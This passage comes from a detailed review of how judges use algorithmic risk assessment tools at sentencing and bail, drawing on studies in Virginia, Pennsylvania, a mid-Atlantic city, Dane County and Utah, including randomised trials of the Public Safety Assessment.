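Young defendants would have fared worse relative to older ones. With judges free to depart from the recommendation, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 points relative to older defendants, well below any figure in the last column. But these are relative changes. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, so the first row implies that incarceration would have fallen from its level before the tool by about 23 points for older defendants and 10 points for younger ones.

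The results for race depend more on the assumptions. Across the four versions, the estimated change in Black defendants' chance of incarceration relative to other defendants ranges from −2.3 to +3.4 points, and none of the estimates is statistically significant.

The simulation also assumes that prosecutors would have kept the same charges and plea offers once diversion became automatic. It covers only sentences. In 2019 the researchers declined to simulate crime because of the selective labels problem.

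### A wrong forecast or a different aim

Perhaps judges were lenient with young defendants because they underestimated the risk. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but a nervous 20-year-old with a short record may not look dangerous. The cover sheet would not have corrected that impression, because it did not show how many points came from age.

Or judges may have known the risk and thought that young people deserved less punishment. American law has long taken this view. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have special provisions for young adults. Stevenson, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, points out that youth makes an offender less blameworthy but more likely to offend again, and that a judge who relies on a score may never weigh the two, because the score includes only the risk of reoffending. Her work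 with Slobogin found that age accounts for roughly 60% of the violence score from COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, according to San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*. A law review article, *Young and Dangerous*, objects that such tools lead to longer sentences for young offenders than for older ones who committed the same crime.

Stevenson and Doleac favour the second explanation, and the wider pattern gives it some support. Judges were also lenient to women and unemployed people, which looks more like mercy than bad forecasting. A judge may hesitate to separate a mother from her children, or feel more sympathy for someone who sold drugs because he had no job. But a departure unrelated to risk is not necessarily a good one, and the longer sentences for Black defendants don't reflect any aim that a court could defend.

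Data on reoffending cannot show whether judges who divert young defendants underestimate their risk or knowingly accept it. Suppose that 30% of young defendants and 20% of older ones would be reconvicted if diverted, and that two judges both divert the young and jail the old. One judge believes that only 10% of the young will reoffend. The other knows that the figure is 30% but thinks a 20-year-old should get a second chance. The judges differ in what they believe and value, but their sentences and the reconvictions that follow are identical. This problem is separate from selective labels. Even a researcher who knew what every jailed defendant would have done could not tell the two judges apart.

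To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask judges to predict each defendant's risk of reoffending before sentencing. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they tell some judges how often young defendants reoffend and see whether those judges become less lenient. If they do, their earlier leniency was at least partly a mistake.

Better information could reduce crime if judges are making mistakes, but judges who are showing mercy will go on doing so however accurate the score is. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research probably counted some deliberate leniency as error. Their example is a simulation of bail decisions that suggested an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. At bail, where judges have fewer legitimate aims, researchers have gone further in measuring which overrides improve on the algorithm.

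### What Virginia's judges said

Surveys show more directly what judges think, though judges may not describe their own habits accurately. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) studied why decision makers so often fail to use risk assessment tools consistently, with Virginia as their main case. One judge they quote compared using the tools to going to psychics. In a 2018 statewide survey, which Stevenson and Doleac summarise, only half of judges said they "always" or "almost always" considered the nonviolent scale's results. On another question, 38% said they relied "primarily on judicial experience".

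Judges also varied in how well they knew the tool. Its results had appeared as ticks on cover sheets for more than a decade, but only 29% of the state's judges called themselves "very familiar" with it, according to San Quentin News. Judges who don't know what the tick means may sentence against it without disagreeing with the tool.

The survey took place long after the sentences that Stevenson and Doleac analysed, and by then the commission had removed employment and marital status from the scale. That revision probably matters little here, because the researchers found no change in sentences or reoffending when it took effect. The survey also doesn't show how much the tool influenced the judges who considered it.

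Some judges may have overridden the risk assessment because they had nowhere else to send defendants. Stevenson and Doleac cite later research by Garrett and colleagues suggesting that judges diverted more low-risk defendants in counties that offered an alternative, such as mental health treatment. An override for lack of a treatment place does not mean that the forecast was wrong or that the judge had a different aim.

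### Pennsylvania's unread label

Pennsylvania's judges used their tool even less. In 2010 the legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool, and courts began using it in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

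The tool adds up points for age, gender, current offence and criminal record, to a maximum of 18. It does not recommend a sentence. If a defendant scores as low-risk or high-risk, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information" to suggest that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the person's background. For everyone in between, it shows "NA". The commission hoped that the reports would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

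Pruss gives three organisational reasons for the lack of interest:

- County habits. Some judges ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases and others almost never, and none wanted to change. In Philadelphia and Allegheny County, the reports mostly contained things that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".
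- Changes to the tool. An earlier design showed judges the score and how it compared with other people's. The commission received more than 100 public comments, nearly all hostile and many about racial bias, and it removed the most controversial parts. The final label is the same for the safest defendants and the most dangerous.
- Poor communication. The pandemic disrupted the commission's training plans. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where on the form the label appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that the county had such a tool.

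Distrust of algorithms was not the main cause. About half the judges worried that a formula would miss a defendant's humanity, but a small majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the system. Some preferred a more detailed tool that their own probation department already used. Experienced judges often said that a tool might help newer colleagues but not them. Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but each said this did not apply to them.

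Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss tried to recruit took part, which is a small sample. Some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so those who agreed probably knew more than most, and even they ignored it. The commission's figures also show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss's finding that judges did not use the tool is therefore better supported than her explanation, which rests largely on what they told her.

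Pruss, who has campaigned against such technology, argues that risk assessment tools should be abolished because they cost a great deal and have not shown benefits. A later review, by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi in 2026, gives some support to her doubts about the benefits. It concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But Pennsylvania's judges never saw a risk score, so the state is a poor test of whether one can help a judge at sentencing.

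## Bail judges who override: which overrides improve on the algorithm

A sentencing judge who overrides a tool may be accepting a higher risk of reoffending for the sake of mercy. Bail judges have fewer grounds for doing this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where the law tells bail judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Researchers can therefore evaluate overrides there by whether they reduced that risk.

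### Similar cases, different judges

Judges disagree a good deal even when no tool's advice is at issue. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After hearing from the prosecution and the defence, each magistrate chose between a personal bond, which lets the person go without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

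When the researchers matched similar cases, a single magistrate decided them the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. The 55% figure probably doesn't describe all hearings, because two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases were probably more contested than most. Still, the gap between 76% and 55% means a defendant's chances depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case.

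The researchers also tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a short series of yes-or-no questions about age, record and charge. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the questions reproduced at least 85% of decisions. But 85% is only slightly better than guessing "no personal bond" every time, which would be right in 82.5% of cases overall.

No good set of questions could predict 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of these decisions and found that every one involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or a detail from the hearing that the database lacked. A decision that looks erratic in the data may therefore rest on a fact missing from the data a tool uses. Researchers need to know what defendants did after release to tell whether such decisions are better than a tool's.

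### Overrides in both directions

The mid-Atlantic city has used a pretrial tool since the mid-2000s. A 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 bail hearings there before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The abstract of the published article repeats the working paper's main results.

Like the PSA, the tool adds up points to give one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores a 6 for new arrest and releasing everyone else, in many cases with regular check-ins by phone or in person. The researchers call the first group, about 16% of cases, high-risk and the rest low-risk.

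Judges receive a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts the tool does not use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. A pretrial officer can add warnings, for example that the defendant has threatened a witness. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes.

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. They released 54% of the high-risk defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing. The recommendation still influenced judges, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

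These override rates depend on how the researchers treated money bail, which the tool never recommends. The researchers counted defendants who paid bail as released and those who could not pay as detained. Of the high-risk defendants who were released, 82% paid bail. If a judge set the same bail for two high-risk defendants and only one could pay, the judge was counted as overriding the recommendation for the one who paid and following it for the other. For low-risk defendants, also counting paid bail as an override would raise the rate from 12% to about 40%.

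### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers intended, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the researchers ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

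Some of those low scorers were in jail, so the selective labels problem applies here too. The researchers estimate the missing outcomes in four steps:

1. They rely on the way the court assigns cases. It runs day and night, and judges rotate through shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends on the time of arrest. Among people who come in at comparable times, lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants, and the researchers' checks of the recorded facts support this.
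2. They estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. Suppose that one judge releases 80% of defendants, of whom 12% miss court or get rearrested, and another releases 90%, of whom 13% do. A line through those two points reaches 14% at full release. The researchers fitted a line through all 62 judges and got 14.7%.
3. They repeat this for people at or below a given score. The lowest-scoring 80% of defendants would have had a misconduct rate of 13.0% if all of them had been free. That is how the algorithm would perform at an 80% release rate. Other cut-offs give 11.5% at a release rate of 69% and 14.5% at 95%.
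4. They compare each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's rate at the same level of release.

The table compares two hypothetical judges, who each handle 1,000 comparable cases and release 800 people, with the researchers' estimates for the algorithm and for a lottery.

| Who chooses the 800 to release | People who miss court or get rearrested | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 136 | 17.0% |
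| Lottery | 118 | 14.7% |
| Algorithm | 104 | 13.0% |
| Judge B | 92 | 11.5% |

Judge A's choices lead to 32 more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's, and Judge B's to 12 fewer. If a third judge, Judge C, releases 950 people and 138 of them miss court or get rearrested, that is more cases than Judge A has, but the rate of 14.5% is the same as the algorithm would achieve by releasing that many people. Judge C is more lenient than the tool's designers but as good as the tool at telling who is risky.

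The estimates depend heavily on step 2. Without it, the court's records are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But the extrapolation is short, since many judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

### Nine in ten judges did worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among people whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. Before correction, 76% of judges had a higher rate than the algorithm. The 90% estimate corrects for luck, which can make a judge with few cases look better or worse than they are, and assumes that judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve.

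When only violent arrests counted, 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 76% when only missed court dates counted. The opposite would be expected if judges were tolerating missed court dates to concentrate on preventing violence, which might be reasonable. A machine-learning model that used the same facts as the tool did better than 95% of judges.

The evidence is much weaker for the more startling claim that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery. For every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom 132 missed court or got rearrested. The researchers estimate that 147 would have done so if judges had released all 1,000. If that is right, the 170 people in jail would have added only 15, a rate of 9% compared with 16% for the people released, which would mean that judges were jailing the safer defendants.

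But the estimate of 147 has a margin of error of about 20. The people in jail might have added as many as 35, a rate of 21%, which would mean judges were jailing the riskier defendants after all. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery also falls to 41% if the researchers ignore differences between shifts, and to 20% if only missed court dates count. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm under all of these changes.

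All 62 judges saw the tool's scores, so the study compares judges using the tool with the tool alone. It does not show whether these judges would have decided better or worse without the scores.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what good overrides have in common, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into 19 they call high-skill and 43 they call low-skill. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably were worse. As a group, the 19 still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other 43 had a rate 3.5 points above it. Luck probably exaggerates both differences, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to compare them with the algorithm.

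The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and treated the facts used to calculate the score similarly. They differed more in how they treated facts the tool leaves out. The table shows how many percentage points each fact changed a defendant's chance of release, compared with defendants who had the same score and were otherwise similar on paper.

| Fact in the judge's report | 19 better judges | 43 other judges |
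|---|---|---|
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |

According to the researchers, violent charges and aggravating factors predict misconduct, while an out-of-state address or a missing phone number barely predicts it, though they do not publish those estimates. The better judges gave more weight to the violent charge and less to the address. The difference was largest among high-risk defendants. In that group, a violent charge against an adult lowered the chance of release by 15 percentage points with the better judges and by less than 3 with the others.

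The figures for aggravating factors already control for the pretrial officer's own advice to override the tool, which lowered the chance of release by more than 20 percentage points in both groups of judges. So the less accurate judges did heed officers' warnings that came with this advice, but they paid less attention to warnings that came without it.

The facts in the report account for only about 1 point of the 43 judges' 3.5-point shortfall and for none of the better judges' advantage. The rest may come from details the researchers could not code, from how judges combined the facts, or from chance.

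Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 10 percentage points less likely than other judges to set money bail for defendants with the same score, and more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. If supervision gets people to court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who would otherwise have missed court.

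Overrides are more clearly bad after a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a violent felony, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release. Such an arrest is almost no guide to the next defendant's risk, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Yet over the following four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points on average before returning to normal. Most of the extra people detained were low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not measurably fall. Non-white defendants' chance of release dropped by 10 points, while white defendants' barely changed. The 43 less accurate judges accounted for the drop in release rates, although the difference between them and the more accurate judges falls just short of statistical significance.

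In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, those who made better overrides put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford when deciding on money bail, while the others put more weight on race. With so few respondents, these answers are useful mainly as a lead for further research.

### How much 62 judges can tell us

Although the data cover nearly 38,000 cases, conclusions about judges rest on a sample of only 62. Ten percent of that sample is about six people, and the margin of error on that share runs from almost zero to about 20 percent.

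It also limits what the study can show about how judges' characteristics relate to their performance. Judges with more than the median experience were 0.7 percentage points more likely to be in the better group, but the margin of error is about 23 points either way, so experience could matter a good deal in either direction. The same goes for gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor, none of which showed a clear relationship with performance.

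Former police officers were the exception, as they were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. On a continuous measure of performance, defendants' misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were 2.5 percentage points higher under former officers than under other judges, and most of that difference remained after accounting for the judges' other characteristics. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without weighing alternatives, but they did not test that idea. Because they examined several characteristics, the one clear result may also be due to chance.

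Differences between judges persisted over time. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who looked 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half was on average 0.7 points worse in the second. The researchers still consider the estimates too noisy to grade individual judges reliably, so a court could not use these data to pick out its six best judges and let only them override the tool.

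More pressure on judges does not seem to produce better overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This fits Albright's account of blame in Kentucky.

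### When judges follow release recommendations more often

If most overrides make decisions worse, courts might do better when judges override less. A report from the research organisation RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), examined this by comparing judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who seldom do. The recommendations were advisory, and 15% of the judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

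Judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and previous occupation helped predict how often the judge followed the recommendations. Half of the variation between judges was unexplained by anything the researchers could observe, much as in Kentucky.

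The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the tool followed it more often, courts could release more people and narrow the racial gap without reducing public safety.

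That conclusion assumes that the two groups of judges had similar defendants, and that reluctant judges would get the same results as willing ones if they followed the tool more often. Judges who often follow the tool may also be good at spotting the cases where it is wrong, and telling other judges to comply more would not give them that skill. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who overrode more did somewhat worse relative to the algorithm, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. In 2026 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still described the evidence on when overrides help or harm as limited.

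RAND's findings on safety also cover only recommendations to release, so a court cannot use them to predict what would happen if its judges began to follow recommendations to detain. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected recommendations to detain more than half the time.

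## Wisconsin and Utah: randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, has run randomised trials of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four counties in Utah. Researchers in Kentucky, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city had to rely on legal changes, cut-offs and shift schedules in place of random assignment.

### Nine facts and a local rule

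Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the development of the PSA, which finished in 2013. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that its developers wanted a tool that needed no interview with the arrested person and would be informative anywhere in the United States. Its nine facts therefore all come from records:

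- the person's age
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was already pending
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier violent conviction
- any missed court date in the past two years
- any older missed court date
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

Each county writes its own decision-making framework, the rule that turns the scores into a recommendation. Dane County's framework recommended cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit), as well as a level of supervision for people who were released.

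The printout that judges received listed the scores, the nine facts, the events behind them and the recommendation. The trials therefore measure their combined effect. They can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, which Albright did in Kentucky, or separate either effect from that of summarising the person's record.

### One commissioner in Dane County

In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds the first hearing after an arrest. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the PSA printout to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer if the case number was even, and the software blocked staff from printing it if the number was odd. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and no official could think of a way to manipulate the numbers.

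Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. Although the trial has thousands of cases, it therefore provides little evidence of how a different commissioner would have used the PSA.

Hanson told the researchers how he read the printout. He began with the score for missed court dates and the facts behind it, especially anything in the past two years. Then he checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and looked at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He also gave less weight to the framework's recommendation, because he suspected it came from a hurried debate about community standards rather than from evidence. When his decisions moved towards the recommendation, the scores and the criminal history may have been the main reason.

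He still called the PSA "the best tool I have" and told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on defendants' conduct or time in jail.

Hanson also thought he had become better at guessing the PSA's results when he couldn't see them. Some people came before him more than once, sometimes with a printout and sometimes without, so he may also have remembered their records. If he applied what he had learned from the PSA to the odd-numbered cases, the trial underestimates the tool's influence.

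Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes. Even without a printout, the commissioner could hear from both a prosecutor and a public defender. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one.

### Decisions moved but outcomes did not

The PSA appears to have made almost no difference to the total number of signature bonds. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2023) used 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest. The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without a PSA printout and 705 in the 948 cases with one.

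But the printout did change who got them. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the same cases.

| PSA recommendation | Signature bonds, PSA hidden | Signature bonds, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

The commissioner became slightly more lenient where the PSA recommended leniency and harsher where it did not, and the two changes cancelled out in the total. His rate of agreement with the PSA rose from 69.9% (659 of 943) to 75.5% (716 of 948), a statistically significant increase. If he had assigned the same number of signature bonds at random, he would have agreed with the PSA about 57% of the time.

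Decisions also became more uniform. Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less in cases with a printout.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all 30 months of the trial, with two years of follow-up. It again found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

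Police made new arrests in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not rank people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for missed court dates missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that about 95% of arrested people would behave the same way with a signature bond as with cash bail, and that only about 5% would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail.

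If the 5% figure is right, the trial could hardly have found an effect on crime, even if the tool had been perfect. Of every 100 people with a score of 5, about 13 moved from a signature bond to cash bail because of the printout. If 5% of those 13 could be deterred, the change would prevent less than one arrest per 100 people.

Time in jail may well have stayed the same because extra leniency for some defendants offset extra harshness for others. Weak deterrence does not explain it, since people who cannot pay bail stay in jail whether or not bail deters anyone.

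Imai and colleagues also found signs in the first-year data that the PSA made the commissioner more lenient with women and stricter with high-scoring men. It may also have been followed by more violent arrests among women. Greiner and colleagues distrust the result on violent arrests, because only 10 of their 2,262 cases involved a woman without a violence flag whom police then arrested for a violent offence. Comparing so many subgroups will also produce a few such differences by chance.

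### Comparing three ways of deciding

In 2025 Ben-Michael and colleagues published a comparison of the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They used the first-year cases, about 40% of the trial, and described the results as an illustration of their method.

The comparison of the commissioner's decisions with and without the PSA uses the method described earlier, which counts needless cash bail and signature bonds that end in rearrest as errors. The counts in Imai and colleagues' 2020 paper work out to about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the PSA, but the margin of error is roughly 70 either way, so the PSA could have reduced errors or increased them. The 2025 paper also finds no significant improvement.

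For the PSA alone, the trial can give only a range. When the commissioner and the PSA agree, they make the same error or none, so only their disagreements matter. Among the 943 cases without a printout there were two kinds:

- In 195 cases the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. The records show whether police rearrested these people, so researchers can tell whether cash bail would have been needless.
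- In 89 cases the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash. Nobody knows what these people would have done with a signature bond.

If police rearrested 60 of the 195, about the rate for everyone with a signature bond, the other 135 would have faced needless cash bail under the PSA. The 89 unknown outcomes could reduce the PSA's disadvantage or add to it. For the two extremes, the table shows the number of errors the PSA alone would make minus the number the commissioner made.

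| If the 89 had received signature bonds | Needless cash bail | Signature bonds ending in rearrest | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police rearrest none of them | +46 | −60 | −14 |
| Police rearrest all of them | +135 | +29 | +164 |

In this example, the PSA alone would impose needless cash bail on at least 46 more people than the commissioner did, whatever the 89 would have done. It is unclear whether the PSA would make more errors in total.

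Ben-Michael and colleagues' actual estimates show the same pattern. The PSA alone leads to significantly more needless cash bail, with no clear difference in releases that end in rearrest. The researchers narrow the range by combining the two halves of the trial. Randomisation gives both halves a similar mix of people, and fewer outcomes are missing in the half where the commissioner had the printout, because he set cash bail against the PSA's advice less often.

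The ranking also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. In the estimates for new arrests, the commissioner alone is clearly better than the PSA alone if needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in rearrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Someone who thinks a new crime is far worse than needless bail could therefore still favour the PSA, but the trial provides no evidence that it is better.

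The PSA alone appears harsher than the commissioner mainly because of where the county set the threshold for recommending cash bail. In the cases without a printout, the framework recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the commissioner required it 25% of the time. A more lenient framework could have used the same scores to recommend it less often. The Dane County comparison doesn't separate the framework's strictness from the PSA's ability to rank people by risk, so it is weak evidence that the commissioner predicted better. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each bail judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

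Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioner did. They then looked for cases in which showing the commissioner the PSA would help, and found them only where the violence flag was on and the other two scores were relatively high. Even the best rule for when to show it cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

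All these comparisons assume that the printout affects defendants only through the bail decision, which may not have been true in Dane County. The defendant was in the courtroom, where the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing his decision, though hearing a score read out probably changes few people's behaviour. Different supervision might have more effect. The county's pretrial office chose the supervision level itself in cases without a printout, but in cases with one it used the framework's level unless the commissioner specified another. However, the final report found no difference in outcomes that would suggest a large effect.

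### Utah's paper files

In Utah, judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. The judge logged into an online system and read the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer. The judge could also search for the defendant's criminal history. The defendant was not present, and no lawyer spoke for either side.

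The trial randomised people instead of cases, so judges received the PSA for all of a person's arrests or for none. The analysis covers the first arrests of 9,855 people. It excludes anyone with records from other states that Utah's software could not read, so the results may not apply to people with out-of-state records.

The researchers classified each recommendation and each decision as either release without cash bail or anything else. The table shows the share of all cases with each combination of recommendation and decision. The last figure in each column is 100% minus the other three.

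| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release, judge releases | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommends release, judge requires cash | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA does not recommend release, judge releases | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA does not recommend release, judge requires cash | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 42.3% of the time when the PSA was hidden and 48.3% when it was shown (the first row plus the last). When the PSA recommended release, judges released 20.2% of people if they had not seen it (13.3 ÷ 66.0) and 28.1% if they had (18.0 ÷ 64.1). These release rates are the first row divided by the sum of the first two.

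Utah's judges still rejected nearly three-quarters of the PSA's recommendations to release, but seeing the PSA made them about 40% more likely to release the people it recommended for release. With nearly 5,000 people in each group, a change of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA did not recommend release, judges released 15% of people if they had not seen it and 16% if they had. Unlike the commissioner in Dane County, they became more lenient with people recommended for release without becoming harsher with the rest.

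Within two years, police had rearrested about 16% of people whose judge had no PSA and 17% of those whose judge had one (calculated from the paper's raw figures). This difference could be due to chance.

The same figures allow a rough version of the Dane County error count. For every 1,000 defendants, judges with the PSA released 53 more without cash bail. About 8 more of these releases ended in rearrest, so about 45 more people avoided unnecessary cash bail. By this count, the PSA improved decisions unless one rearrest is worse than about five unnecessary uses of cash bail. But the estimate of 8 is imprecise, and anything from 2 to 15 would fit the data.

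Utah's judges had been requiring cash from 82% of defendants, most of whom would probably have stayed out of trouble. Almost any push towards release would therefore reduce the total number of errors, if both kinds count equally, so the reduction doesn't mean that the PSA made judges better at telling who was risky.

### What a risk score leaves out

Imai and colleagues use the Utah trial to argue that courts are predicting the wrong thing. A risk score estimates the chance that someone will be rearrested if released without cash bail. It says nothing about whether cash bail would lower that chance. The researchers sort defendants into four types:

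| Type | Rearrested if released without cash bail? | Rearrested if the judge requires cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest, but cash bail would cut the first person's risk to 10% and leave the second person's unchanged. A judge then has a reason to require cash from only the first, but a conventional tool gives both the same score. This difference matters in Dane County, where Danser and colleagues estimate that cash bail would have prevented rearrest for only about 5% of people.

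A "triage score" would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each type, and officials would decide how good or bad each decision is for each type. For instance, they might count cash bail as worse for a safe person than for a preventable one, even though the court's records would look the same because neither is rearrested.

Imai and colleagues have worked out how to evaluate decisions in this way, but they have not built a triage score that a court could use. The main obstacle is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail. Their method therefore requires data on everything that influenced the judge. The researchers are more likely to have those data for Utah than for Dane County, because they obtained the files that the Utah judges read, including the officers' statements, and no lawyers made unrecorded arguments. The method also requires officials to value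 the outcome under each possible decision separately and add up the values. With only two possible decisions, this gives the same rankings as an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, so the approach adds most where judges have more options. Utah's judges could choose release, low cash bail, high cash bail or detention without bail.

### Two courts, one shift

The PSA recommended release without cash bail about equally often in the two trials, but the judges' own habits were far apart.

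| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judge releases without cash bail, PSA hidden | 75% | 18% |
| Agreement expected from a lottery at those rates | 57% | 40% |
| Agreement, PSA hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement, PSA shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |

Showing decision-makers the PSA raised their agreement with it by about 6 percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. Comparing only the last row would make it look as if Dane County uses the PSA and Utah mostly ignores it, but most of the difference in agreement was there before anyone saw a score. Without the PSA, Utah's judges agreed with it barely more often than they would have by chance.

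Court procedures may explain some of the difference in leniency. Dane County's commissioner heard from a defence lawyer who could mention the defendant's job or family, while a Utah judge had little besides the police account. Utah's judges may also have thought cash bail a safe initial choice because a later hearing could change it. But the two places differ in their laws, their cases and the frameworks that produced the recommendations, and Dane County's figures largely reflect one man's habits. Two trials are too few to separate these explanations.

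Liking the PSA doesn't seem to have affected its influence much. Hanson praised it and expected it to improve his decisions, but it changed his agreement rate no more than it changed that of the Utah judges, who rejected most of its recommendations to release. His guesses in the cases without a printout may have hidden some of the effect on him.

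## Allegheny County: what hotline screeners did with wrong scores

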